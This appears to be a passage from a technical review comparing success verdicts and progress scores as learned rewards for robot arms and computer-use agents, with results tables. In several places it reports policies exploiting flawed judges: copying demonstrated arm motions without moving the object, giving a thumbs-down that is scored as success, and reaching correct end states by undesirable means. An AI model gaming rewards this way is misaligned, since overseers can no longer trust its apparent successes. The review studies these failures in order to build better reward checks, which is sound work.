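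The policies trained on correct verdicts again performed best, although with 20 attempts the gap between the human and RoboReward could be due to chance. The difference between the two graded judges is less likely to be. Lee and colleagues did not train the real arm on a learned verdict, so this experiment compares judges rather than types of signal.

### A verdict, a comparison and a progress score

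Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also built their rewards from a single VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. They sampled recordings of robots and people from 24 sources, took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording, and used a frame's position in time as its label. From these they trained three separate models:

- The *completion* model outputs 1 if the current frame shows the task done and 0 otherwise.
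- The *progress* model gives the current frame a score of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
- The *contrastive* model compares the current frame with an earlier one and outputs +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal, or −1 if the earlier one is.

The policy was a pretrained vision-language-action model that succeeded in 55.6% of attempts at tasks in the ManiSkill3 simulator. None of the three models had seen this simulator. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scored the scene every ten steps, and the robot received that score at each of the ten steps. The table shows the success rate after training with the VLM as released and with the version that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned.

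| Reward | VLM as released | Fine-tuned VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Contrastive | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| Progress | 54.4% | 58.9% |

Training on the simulator's own reward reached 60.7%.

Before the VLM was fine-tuned, the verdict worked best, and the progress score left the policy slightly worse than it had started. After fine-tuning, the progress score worked best. Fine-tuning barely changed the completion model, whose accuracy on separate recordings went from 69.2% to 69.4%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original VLM was already good at recognising goals. Scoring a half-finished task seems to depend more on training. If so, a developer who can't fine-tune the VLM has more reason to choose a verdict.

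But the differences are small. The fine-tuned progress model beat the completion model by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard error understates the uncertainty, because each figure comes from a single trained policy that Wu and colleagues evaluated five times. When they repeated the training with a query every 5 steps and every 16 steps, the progress model led by 2.3 and 0.8 points, respectively. It led in all three comparisons, but it also had an advantage in its own training, because Wu and colleagues updated the part of the network that processes images for this model and froze it for the other two.

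The progress model's scores were inaccurate in absolute terms, with an average error of 0.30 on recordings it had not seen. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.27 if those frames were spread evenly over the 11 possible labels. But the model was much better at ranking. On attempts by the initial ManiSkill3 policy, its AUROC was 0.87, against 0.66 for the completion model, although this measure puts the completion model at a disadvantage because outputs of only 0 or 1 produce many ties. A reward can evidently be useful even when its scale is wrong, as long as better states tend to score higher.

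Adding the three rewards together gave 55.3%, lower than any of the fine-tuned models achieved alone. Wu and colleagues also trained policies on other teams' progress scores, reaching 57.4% with Robometer, 53.4% with RoboReward-8B and 51.1% with TOPReward. With Wu and colleagues' own model included, the four progress models differed by up to 8 points, four times the gap between the team's progress and completion models. Completion verdicts from the off-the-shelf VLM did slightly better than all three of the other teams' progress scores, so the choice of model mattered more here than whether it judged progress or completion.

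On real robots, Wu and colleagues tested only the progress score, which they used to select training data. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by the initial policy, scored up to ten frames from each attempt, and averaged the three highest scores. They added extra copies of the best attempts to the training set, cut the promising ones off just after their scores peaked, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting data.

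| Task | Initial policy | Scores from the VLM as released | Scores from the fine-tuned VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Each success rate comes from 60 trials. The fine-tuned model improved the policy on all four tasks, although the 12-point gain on the can task could be due to chance. The original VLM's scores made the drawer policy much worse. Wu and colleagues did not select attempts with the completion model, so their results don't show whether a verdict would have worked as well.

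### Progress scores for an untrained policy

Both comparisons started with policies that already had some skill. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested progress scores on policies trained from scratch on two simulated tasks from the LIBERO-90 collection. They chose tasks on which a sparse success reward eventually leads to nearly 100% success, so they could compare how quickly policies learned.

The version of Robometer used in this test was trained on 1,709 successful and 1,929 failed recordings of other LIBERO tasks. Policies trained on its reward learned two to four times as efficiently as those trained on the sparse success reward. Policies learned more slowly from versions trained without the failed recordings. The result covers only two tasks, with five runs each, but it shows that a learned progress reward can help a policy trained from scratch.

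In their experiment with recorded data, the team used a small SO-101 arm to compare Robometer with a sparse success reward and RoboReward's five grades. They tried three discount factors for each reward and reported the best result. Robometer's scores for individual frames worked best with the lowest factor, 0.9, presumably because they give useful feedback long before the end of an episode. RoboReward's grades did about as well as the sparse reward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues say this is because five coarse grades offer less guidance and because RoboReward often graded poor attempts highly. The advantage of progress scores in this experiment thus depended on their being detailed and fairly accurate.

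### A success detector that beat five progress models

The strongest result for verdicts comes from Liu and colleagues, who published a method called VLMeg in October 2026. They argue that reward models which predict progress work well for fine-tuning but poorly from scratch. VLMeg instead asks the VLM a yes-or-no question, and it takes considerable care over how it does so:

1. Before training, the developer fine-tunes a video generator on three to five expert videos of the task.
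2. At the start of each episode, the generator produces a video of the task being completed from the current scene. Its last frames become reference images of success.
3. During the episode, a small network compares every camera image with these references. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the verdict is 0 and the system skips the VLM.
4. Otherwise, the system picks the most similar image and sends it to GPT-5.5, together with the first image of the episode, the last generated frame and a description of the task. GPT-5.5 answers 1 or 0.

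Two small tests motivated this design. Liu and colleagues collected 20 images from a task in which the robot turns a faucet. Half showed success, and half showed the arm posed as if it had succeeded, with the faucet untouched. The VLM classified all 20 correctly when given the reference images, but its accuracy without them was 42%, slightly worse than guessing.

A later test used 20 images in which the arm's pose differed from that in the expert video. The VLM accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so Youden's J was zero. This is why VLMeg looks for the image closest to the reference. The failures in the first test were relatively easy to recognize, though, because none showed a partly turned faucet.

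The selection step, which Liu and colleagues call gating, also introduces errors. If the robot succeeds in a way that never resembles the generated video, the verdict is always 0. Because the system evaluates the best-matching moment of the episode, it can also count an episode as a success when the robot opens a drawer and then knocks it shut.

Liu and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 12 tasks in MetaWorld, a simulator in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and handles objects. They compared VLMeg with RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC, RoboDopamine and a version of RoboDopamine they fine-tuned on the same expert videos. VLMeg did best on all 12 tasks. Several progress models reached fairly high success rates on tasks that need little precision, such as closing a door or a drawer. VLMeg's advantage was clearest when the robot had to interact precisely with an object.

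Fine-tuning RoboDopamine improved it on some tasks but made it worse on others, including closing the door. A few similar successes are probably too little data to fine-tune a progress model, especially without any failures. Training a policy for 300,000 steps took 6.6 hours with VLMeg, 5.5 with RoboDopamine and 5.2 with RoboReward. Generating videos took up almost half of VLMeg's time.

### What the success detector needed to work

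VLMeg does not train on verdicts alone. At each step t, the robot receives

reward = exploration reward at step t + λ · verdict

where the verdict is the same for the whole episode and λ is 10. The exploration reward has two parts. One pays the robot when the camera image becomes more similar to a target frame in the generated video, and the target moves to a later frame once the robot gets close. The other pays when the camera image matches a later frame than any it has matched before, with larger payments for later frames.

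This exploration reward is itself a progress score, computed by comparing images rather than by querying a VLM. Liu and colleagues call its first part a progress reward. Their result therefore compares a verdict combined with a progress score against progress scores alone.

They removed one component at a time to see what each contributed:

- *Without the verdict*, the robot explored efficiently but could earn a high reward by copying the arm movements in the video without moving the object.
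- *Without the exploration reward*, the verdicts were still more reliable than without gating, but the robot earned them too rarely to learn efficiently.
- *Without gating*, GPT-5.5 judged the last image of every episode. It made more mistakes, and the policies did worse despite more calls to the VLM.

The balance between the two rewards, set by λ, also mattered. Liu and colleagues tried values of 1, 10 and 50 on two tasks, opening a faucet and sliding a plate sideways. At 1, the exploration reward dominated, and the robot learned the faucet task poorly and the plate task slowly. At 50, it did well on the faucet task but became unstable and much worse on the plate task. Only 10 worked well on both. SRPO, which gives failures a graded reward below that of a success, was similarly sensitive to the size of the reward for failures.

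For every progress model in the main comparison except Robometer, Liu and colleagues computed one score when the episode ended and gave it to every step. A robot that approached the faucet well and then missed it therefore received the same reward for the approach as for the miss. They mention no exploration reward in their description of these baselines. Robometer provided rewards every two steps during the episode, but they used it with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

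Model size is another difference. The progress models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, while VLMeg used GPT-5.5. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Cosmos-Reason2-8B, an open model similar in size to the progress models, the policies did much worse on all four tasks they tried. GPT-4.1 came close to GPT-5.5 on some tasks but was less consistent. So a large part of VLMeg's advantage may come from using a much stronger VLM. Liu and colleagues would fairly reply that a developer can get verdicts from a closed model without any fine-tuning, but GVL can also get progress scores from a closed model, and they did not include GVL in their comparison.

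Liu and colleagues also tested VLMeg on a real Franka arm that had to close a drawer, put an apple on a plate and stack two cubes. A person could take over the arm during training, which helped it reach states similar to those in the generated video and so trigger more verdicts. Success rose steadily with VLMeg, and the person intervened less over time. When the arm was trained with RoboReward, the only other reward in this test, interventions remained frequent and success did not rise reliably. They report that RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near misses from successes. As in the simulation, only VLMeg's reward came with guidance from a generated video.

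### A tuned verdict against untuned scores

Gumbsch and colleagues also found that binary verdicts worked better than graded scores in MetaWorld, without an exploration reward. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses three demonstrations to tune a success detector's instruction. They compared it with the same detector before tuning and with three graded rewards: RoboReward, GVL and RoboCLIP, which scores a video by its similarity to a demonstration.

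Every reward was given once per episode, at the end. The training algorithm, IBRL, starts with a policy that has learned to imitate demonstrations and trains a second one by reinforcement learning. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and the robot takes the one predicted to earn more reward. The tasks were hard enough that even policies trained on the simulator's own reward peaked at 60–80%.

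Demo2Reward did best of the learned rewards on the four tasks and came close to the simulator's reward on one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine. GVL and the untuned detector each had some success, but far less than the simulator's reward. RoboReward and RoboCLIP did not produce useful policies.

The untuned detector also did poorly, so a binary output alone was not enough for good results. Tuning the detector's instruction made it do better. GVL's prompt included a demonstration with completion percentages, but nobody searched for wording that would reduce its errors. RoboReward received only the basic task description.

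RoboReward's failure surprised Gumbsch and colleagues, since Lee and colleagues had trained successful policies with it. They suspected the scale of the reward, because IBRL was designed for binary rewards. They tried RoboReward's grades in three forms on two tasks: the original 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and converted to a binary reward that counted a 4 or 5 as success. None led to consistent success. This small test is useful because it changes the type of signal while keeping the reward model the same. If the model's grades are poor enough, converting them to binary rewards doesn't make the policy succeed.

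They also tried a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in place of their untuned 8-billion-parameter detector, but it did no better and sometimes did worse. GVL, which used the larger model throughout, performed worse than the tuned 8-billion-parameter detector. A larger VLM therefore does not always give better judgments, although GPT-5.5 clearly helped VLMeg.

### The same reward model in different laboratories

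All of these comparisons include RoboReward, but its results vary widely. In Lee and colleagues' own real-robot tests, it raised success from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, success fell from 56% to 53%, and in MetaWorld RoboReward rarely produced a policy that worked. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that a model trained on videos of real robots may not transfer well to simulated ones. That would fit these results and also explain why Robometer, whose training data included simulations, did better in ManiSkill3.

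But in a real-robot bowl experiment by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward trained a weaker policy than Robometer did. They blame this on RoboReward giving top grades to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object.

In this setup, a top grade for the wrong movement rewarded that movement and also ended the episode, because the system treated a top grade as success. The arm then reset before it could attempt the actual task, so the policy had fewer chances to learn what came next.

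This experiment compares two progress models, but both were also used to detect success, and RoboReward failed most visibly at that. Robometer has a separate output trained to recognise success, while RoboReward's highest progress grade was treated as success. A progress score that works well as a reward may still be a poor signal for when to stop.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the design of the four experiments that tested both signals. The first two favoured progress and the last two favoured verdicts.

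| | Robomimic | ManiSkill3 | VLMeg in MetaWorld | Demo2Reward in MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on demonstrations | Untrained | Trained on demonstrations |
| Labels for the judge | Simulator | Time elapsed in recordings | Verdict: none. Scores: robot recordings | Verdict: three labelled demonstrations. Scores: other recordings or none |
| Tuned to the task | All versions, in the same simulator | No version | Verdict: reference images and a detailed prompt. Scores: one of five models | Verdict: instruction. Scores: GVL saw an example |
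| Size of the judge | Same for all | Same for all, 8 billion | Verdict: GPT-5.5. Scores: about 4–8 billion | Verdict: 8 billion. RoboReward: 8 billion. GVL: 32 billion |
| Payment | Once, at the end | Every step, updated every ten | Mostly one score, repeated at every step | Once, at the end |
| Precision required | Tabletop manipulation | Long manipulation tasks | From closing a door to fitting a nut on a peg | From pushing a mug to fitting a nut on a peg |
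| Who built the rewards | One team built all of them | One team built all of them | Verdict: the authors. Scores: mostly other teams | Verdict: the authors. Scores: other teams |

The initial policy's skill alone can't explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues and Gumbsch and colleagues both started with policies trained on demonstrations, but they reached opposite results. Liu and colleagues' view that learned progress rewards don't suit training from scratch also conflicts with the LIBERO result, in which Robometer sped up learning from scratch. That version of Robometer had trained on recordings from the same simulator, including failures, while almost none of the progress models in the VLMeg comparison had been prepared for MetaWorld.

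The timing of the reward doesn't fully explain the results either, because the Robomimic and Demo2Reward experiments both gave the reward once, at the end. Timing probably did matter in the VLMeg comparison, because repeating one final score at every step removes the main advantage of a progress score, which is that it can show when the progress happened. Rerunning the progress models with VLMeg's exploration reward would show how much of the gap came from the verdict, which the published results can't establish.

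How well each reward model suited the task explains more of the pattern. Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence because they kept the VLM, the policy and the reward schedule the same, and fine-tuning alone took progress scores from doing worse than success detection to doing better. In the Demo2Reward experiment, a success detector with a tuned instruction outperformed progress models without one. The fine-tuned version of RoboDopamine is a partial exception because it did worse than VLMeg despite being trained on the task, though on only three to five successes.

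The effect of precision is harder to determine because none of the four teams kept the judge fixed and varied only the precision of the task. Progress models did worst against VLMeg on precise tasks, as expected if they give near misses too much credit. But detectors also struggle with fine detail, as the FailBench results on assembly tasks showed. VLMeg had reference images and a much stronger VLM to help with this problem, and its prompt for pressing a button specified that a partly pressed button does not count.

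The experiments also differ in who built the rewards. In each of the two where progress scores did better, one team built every reward from the same VLM. In the two where binary verdicts did better, the researchers compared their own carefully prepared detector with progress models that came mostly from other teams and were not built for the simulator used. These two results can still help a developer choose among released systems, but they are weaker evidence about the type of signal than the Robomimic comparison, which kept nearly everything else equal.

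The Robomimic comparison has the opposite limitation, because its learned detector was a plain one, with no reference images, selected frame or tuned instruction. Plain detectors also did poorly in MetaWorld, where VLMeg without gating and Demo2Reward without a tuned instruction both performed much worse than the full methods. The evidence therefore suggests that a trained progress score works better than a plain detector, and that a carefully prepared detector works better than a progress score used outside its training domain. No team has yet compared a carefully prepared detector with a progress model trained on successes and failures from the same tasks.

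## Verdicts and progress scores for agents that use computers

A camera can usually show whether a robot has opened a drawer. When an agent uses a computer, the result of its task may be in a file, a database or an app that is no longer on the screen. But a program or a second agent can often look up that result directly, which is rarely possible for a robot's task.

### What screenshots leave out

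In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey agents that work through graphical user interfaces (GUIs). They write that a screenshot may not show things such as files, databases, application memory and network activity. They also say that a realistic task takes 50 to 200 steps, usually with a single reward at the end.

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how judging an agent from screenshots can fail. When an agent had to take two photos, its screenshots did not show whether it had succeeded, so even a person could not have judged it reliably from them. Another agent correctly moved a note called "shy_king_copy.md" to a different folder and then returned to the original folder. The last screenshot showed a cluttered list that included "final_shy_king_copy.md", and a model judging the screenshots got the verdict wrong.

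Giving the judge more screenshots can make it less accurate. *SeekJudge* tested this by always including the screenshot that settled the outcome and adding others from the same attempt. Accuracy fell as the number of added screenshots grew, but adding the same amount of meaningless noise did not lower it. The judge apparently confused the decisive screenshot with others that looked relevant.

Developers can avoid judging screenshots when a program can read the final state. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a computer-use model with 397 billion parameters, learned from programs that inspected the computer's state after each attempt. But someone still has to write such a program for each kind of task.

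### Sending a second agent to look

ProRe checks the final state without a program written for the task:

1. A general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the instruction and writes a checking task. For the moved note, this was to find it in the destination folder.
2. After the policy finishes, a second agent carries out the checking task in the same apps.
3. The second agent summarises what it found, and what the policy did, as short claims.
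4. The general-purpose model discards irrelevant claims, compares the rest and outputs success or failure.

Checking whether a task was done is usually easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, the same agent completed 67% of the checking tasks and 54% of the original ones, and checking took 6 steps on average, compared with 15 for the original tasks. Across more than 3,000 attempts, ProRe's verdicts were 93.7% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that used only the recordings.

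Dai and colleagues also added ProRe's parts one at a time. The table shows the error rates implied by their counts.

| Version | TPR | FPR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 94% | 16% | 0.77 |
| Second agent with a generic question | 85% | 6% | 0.80 |
| Checking task written for the instruction | 87% | 4% | 0.83 |
| Comparison of claims added | 94% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Repeated checks added | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |

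Looking at the state removed most of the false positives, but at first it also made the judge reject more real successes, perhaps because the second agent failed to find the evidence. Comparing claims recovered most of those successes. The counts fit a test of 116 attempts, so false positives fell from about nine to three.

Dai and colleagues also derived a formula for how much an accurate judge helps when an agent can retry a task. The agent makes up to N attempts and submits the first one that the judge accepts, or the last one if the judge accepts none. If each attempt succeeds with probability p_a and the judge is right with probability p_c, their lemma gives the final success rate as

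P = (p_a · p_c / q) · [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ] + p_a · (1 − q)ᴺ

where q = p_a · p_c + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_c) is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt. The fraction p_a · p_c / q is the judge's precision. According to the lemma, P rises with the judge's accuracy whenever p_c is above 0.5.

The formula slightly overestimates P. With one attempt, the agent submits it whatever the verdict, so P should equal p_a, but the formula gives 33% when p_a is 20% and p_c is 90%. The error comes from the proof's assumption that the last attempt still has a p_a chance of success after the judge has rejected every attempt, including that one. Replacing N with N − 1 corrects the error, and a more accurate judge still helps if there are at least two attempts.

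With the correction, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time reaches 54% in five attempts with a 90% accurate judge, and 44% with an 80% accurate one. More attempts cannot raise these figures above the judge's precision, which is 69% for the first judge and 50% for the second. The lemma uses the same judge accuracy for successes and failures, but real judges usually have different error rates for the two.

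Retrying with ProRe's verdicts raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. ProRe cost about six cents per attempt, compared with one or two cents for the other judges. Dai and colleagues left reinforcement learning with ProRe to future work, so the lemma and these results concern choosing among attempts, not training a policy.

### Task-specific criteria for a verdict

A judge can also give a wrong verdict by checking the wrong thing. In one example from *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to set the line length in the code editor VS Code to 50. It set a related option to 50 instead, and judges that looked only for the number accepted the attempt.

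The AdaptRubric method first sorts the instruction into one of eight families, such as creating something, deleting something or answering a question. Each family has a fixed list of checks and common mistakes. A model then adds up to two checks based on explicit details in the instruction, or none if it finds nothing reliable to add. A VLM receives the combined criteria with at most ten screenshots and outputs 1 or 0. The policy gets no partial reward for meeting some of the criteria.

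This division of labour is useful when a task has one essential condition. Suppose the instruction is to add a line at the top of a note, and the agent adds it at the bottom. A graded reward might give the attempt most of the credit, since the right text is in the right note. AdaptRubric can check the note, the text and the position separately and still reject it because the position is wrong.

Across eight VLMs, AdaptRubric averaged 86.7% accuracy on 1,409 recorded attempts, compared with 85.0% for ZeroGUI and 82.7% for OS-Themis, two other judging methods. In a separate test with one VLM, removing both kinds of criteria lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 81.5%.

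Xiong and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on MobileWorld, another set of phone tasks, changing only the judge between runs. Its success rate was 19.7% before training, 23.9% after training with AdaptRubric, 23.1% with an older judge called DigiRL, and 22.2% with either ZeroGUI or OS-Themis. MobileWorld has 117 tasks, so AdaptRubric's lead over DigiRL is about one task. The team had also used MobileWorld recordings to write the criteria, which may have given their method a small advantage.

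A low false positive rate did not guarantee useful verdicts. AdaptRubric and OS-Themis had almost the same false positive rates, at 11.2% and 10.8%. But when an agent could stop at the first accepted attempt among seven, AdaptRubric raised success by 11.9 points over choosing at random, while OS-Themis raised it by 2.2 points. OS-Themis was much less accurate overall, so it must have rejected many more successful attempts.

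### Progress labels from successful attempts

*ProgRM* (2025) describes a progress model for an agent that uses the WikiHow phone app. The agent has to find articles, bookmark or rate them, and answer questions about them. Some tasks already give a reward at each milestone, which can serve as a progress label. For environments without milestones, the team derived labels from successful attempts.

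The method finds the *longest common subsequence* of several successful attempts, which is the longest list of steps that appear in the same order in all of them, with other steps allowed in between. If the successes follow clearly different routes, the method groups similar ones and finds a common list, called a recipe, for each group. It then compares a new attempt with the recipe that the attempt completes most fully. A step that matches position κ in a recipe of length L gets the label κ/L, and every other step keeps the previous label.

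Suppose the recipe for bookmarking an article is to tap the search box, type the title, open the article and tap the bookmark. The table applies this recipe to an attempt that shares the article instead of bookmarking it.

| Step | Progress label | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the search box | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Type the title | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Scroll through the results | 0.50 | 0 |
| Open the article | 0.75 | 0.25 |
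| Share the article | 0.75 | 0 |

Labels based on elapsed time would reward the scrolling as much as the search and would not work at all for this failed attempt. The recipe avoids both problems, but it assumes that every matched step is worth the same and that the common steps are the ones that matter.

The team trained a model to predict these labels from the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screen. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward at each step was the change in predicted progress. The progress model, the success detector used for comparison and the policy all started from Qwen2.5-7B, which is a text-only language model rather than a VLM, so it received the screen as text. The team trained the reward models on 10,438 attempts and first trained the policy to imitate successful ones.

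The table shows the results on 150 test tasks, with error rates calculated from the reported counts.

| Policy's training | Tasks completed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84 (56.0%) | | |
| Success verdict | 88 (58.7%) | 92% | 53% |
| Progress, labels from recipes | 89 (59.3%) | 97% | 18% |
| Progress, labels from milestones | 93 (62.0%) | 92% | 4% |

The progress model with automatic labels beat the success detector by one task. The progress model with milestone labels beat it by five, which could still be due to chance on a test of this size. Training for 50% longer raised the milestone version to 101 tasks, but the team did not report an equally long run for the success detector.

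The difference in false positives is much larger but harder to interpret. The number of true successes behind each model's error rates matches the success rate of the policy trained with that model, so the team apparently tested each model on a different policy's attempts. The success detector's FPR of 53% may therefore partly reflect a policy that had learned to produce the failures the detector accepts, as happened with the wrong drawer.

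Some of these failures resembled wrong-object failures. An agent told to give an article a thumbs-up gave it a thumbs-down, and both the success detector and the recipe-based progress model sometimes gave this a high score. On the 51 tasks that required an action within an article, the policies trained on these two models completed 40 and 42, fewer than the 43 completed after imitation alone. The policy trained with milestone labels completed 45. Progress scores, like verdicts, can evidently reward a wrong last step, and better labels reduced the problem.

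### Milestones on top of a correct verdict

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) combines success verdicts with progress scores. Its method, ADMIRE, keeps a correct success reward from the environment and adds rewards for reaching milestones. A language model reads a successful attempt and lists its milestones, such as "search button clicked". When the policy finds a better route, the language model updates the list.

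At each step, the system compares a description of the agent's action with the next milestone on the list. If the two are similar enough, the milestone counts as reached and the system moves on to the next. The payment depends on whether the attempt succeeded:

- *In a success*, only steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward, which discourages detours.
- *In a failure*, every step earns k/K, where k is the number of milestones the attempt reached and K is the total. Steps that reach a milestone also earn a bonus.

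Each step's advantage depends only on that step's reward, so a long failed attempt does not accumulate credit the way the robot did when it hovered short of its goal. The weight on milestone rewards shrinks during training.

Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld and compared ADMIRE with an outcome reward, which is the correct verdict alone, and a process reward, in which a model scores every step. They also tested the policies on MobileMiniWob++, a set of simpler tasks that they had not used for training.

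| Policy and test | Before training | Outcome | Process | ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AndroidWorld | 18.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| 7B, AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 52.1% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 7B, MobileMiniWob++ | 57.6% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 61.1% |

ADMIRE did best in all four rows, and Zheng and colleagues mark its results as statistically significant. Neither the outcome reward nor the process reward was consistently better than the other. A model's graded scores therefore could not replace a correct verdict, but adding milestones to a correct verdict helped.

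They also report that ADMIRE helped most on hard tasks, where the outcome reward did worst. The 7B policy completed 3 of 21 hard tasks (14.3%) before training, 2 (9.5%) after training on the outcome reward and 4 (19.0%) after training with ADMIRE. This sample is too small to support a claim about long tasks.

In tests that changed parts of the method, performance fell most when failures no longer earned partial credit of k/K at every step. It also fell when successes earned this credit too, since the verdict already provided a clear signal for them. Updating the milestones mattered less for the larger policy, which averaged 52.6% with updated milestones and 52.2% with a fixed list written by people.

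ADMIRE needs a few successes, correctly identified by the environment, before it can write any milestones. Zheng and colleagues did not test it with a VLM judging success. If a VLM mistakenly accepted a thumbs-down as a success, ADMIRE could turn that action into a milestone.

### Progress that a program can verify

A check that can read the final state can often read earlier states too. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to measure progress without a learned judge. After every turn, it reruns all the checks that decide success and defines progress as the share that pass.

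In one example task, three checks test whether the agent has moved a wake-up alarm and turned off each of two others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, a second moves the alarm and turns off one of the others, and a third completes all three changes. A success verdict gives these attempts 0, 0 and 1. ProCredit adds half the final progress, which makes the totals 0, 0.33 and 1.5. If the group contained only the first two attempts, GRPO could learn from ProCredit's totals but not from the verdicts, which would both be 0.

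The method also gives credit to the turn that made the progress. Each turn's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards, so a turn that passes a new check gets more credit than the next turn, by exactly the reward it earned. A turn that only reads information earns no reward, so it gets the same credit as the next turn.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, where agents complete everyday tasks by calling the functions of simulated apps. The table shows the share of 168 test tasks that each of three sizes of Qwen3.5 completed, averaged over three training runs.

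| Reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success verdict | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Verdict plus final progress | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Verdict plus progress credited to each turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

All three rows use GRPO and correct rewards, so errors by a judge cannot explain the differences. Adding final progress made no consistent difference, but crediting each turn helped at every model size. For the largest model, however, another algorithm that used only verdicts reached 78.5%, almost the same as ProCredit.

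The benefit probably shrank with size because larger models failed less often. Among groups in which every attempt failed, progress scores still differed between attempts in 55% of groups for the 4B model and 39% for the 9B model. Progress credit should therefore help most on tasks the policy often fails, whatever its size. It cannot add much if the task has only one or two checks, or if all the checks pass on the last turn.

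The discount factor had an even larger effect than the progress credit. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95 reduced success by about 3, 10 and 13 points for the three sizes. Early turns in a long attempt then received less credit, so the policy learned to stop sooner.

### One judge, with and without grades

*SeekJudge* is the closest match to the robot experiments that used one model for both signals. Its judge inspects the screenshots of an attempt one question at a time, then scores the attempt on seven scales, including how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small regression model combines these into an overall score. The judge also scores each step, and the reward is the overall score plus twice the average step score.

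The team trained a policy on presentation-editing tasks with different versions of this reward. Test success was 35.9% with the judge's yes-or-no verdict, 33.6% with its continuous score for the whole attempt, and 38.8% with that score plus step ratings. With a program's verdict instead of the judge's, it was 30.4%. Repeated runs of this kind varied by about 2 points, so the differences between the judge's three versions could easily be due to chance, and grading the whole attempt had no clear advantage over a yes-or-no verdict.

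The comparison with the program is more reliable because it covers two policies and three groups of tasks. On average, training on the judge's graded reward led to a test success rate 3.3 points higher than training on the program's verdict, with a standard error of 1.15. The program also measured test success, which should have favoured the policies trained on its verdicts. Those policies did best on the training tasks, so they may have learned behaviour that did not carry over to new tasks.

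### What carries over from robots

Wrong-object failures take almost the same form in computer use as in robotics. A weak judge mistakes a thumbs-down for a thumbs-up much as it mistakes the upper drawer for the middle one, because most of the action is right. A developer can therefore apply the same check before training, by labelling some of the initial policy's failures and comparing their scores with those of the behaviours they compete with.

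Developers of computer-use agents can reduce false positives by checking the computer's state directly. A program can read the setting that the agent changed, and a second agent can open the folder where a file should be. A robot developer can try a better camera angle or a stricter threshold, but the judge still has to interpret an image. ProRe can also repeat the policy's actions on several simulated phones and inspect them in parallel. The second agent may accidentally save or edit something during an inspection, so ProRe instructs the judge to ignore any effects that agent caused.

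The final state does not show how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) warns that more capable agents may get the right final result by undesirable means, which a check on that result alone would accept. *ViStep-RL* (2026) addresses part of this problem by basing the reward on changes in verified progress and subtracting a fixed amount for each error, such as a broken rule or an unsupported answer. An agent that loses progress and regains it is therefore still penalized for its errors along the way.

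The argument for partial credit is stronger for computer tasks than for short robot tasks. A policy with a 95% chance of getting each of 50 necessary steps right completes the whole task only about 8% of the time, and a verdict doesn't show which step failed. If a program can check the task after each step, it can give partial credit without the errors of a learned progress model. Otherwise, the thumbs-down failures are a reason to keep a separate, carefully checked verdict for the end of the task.
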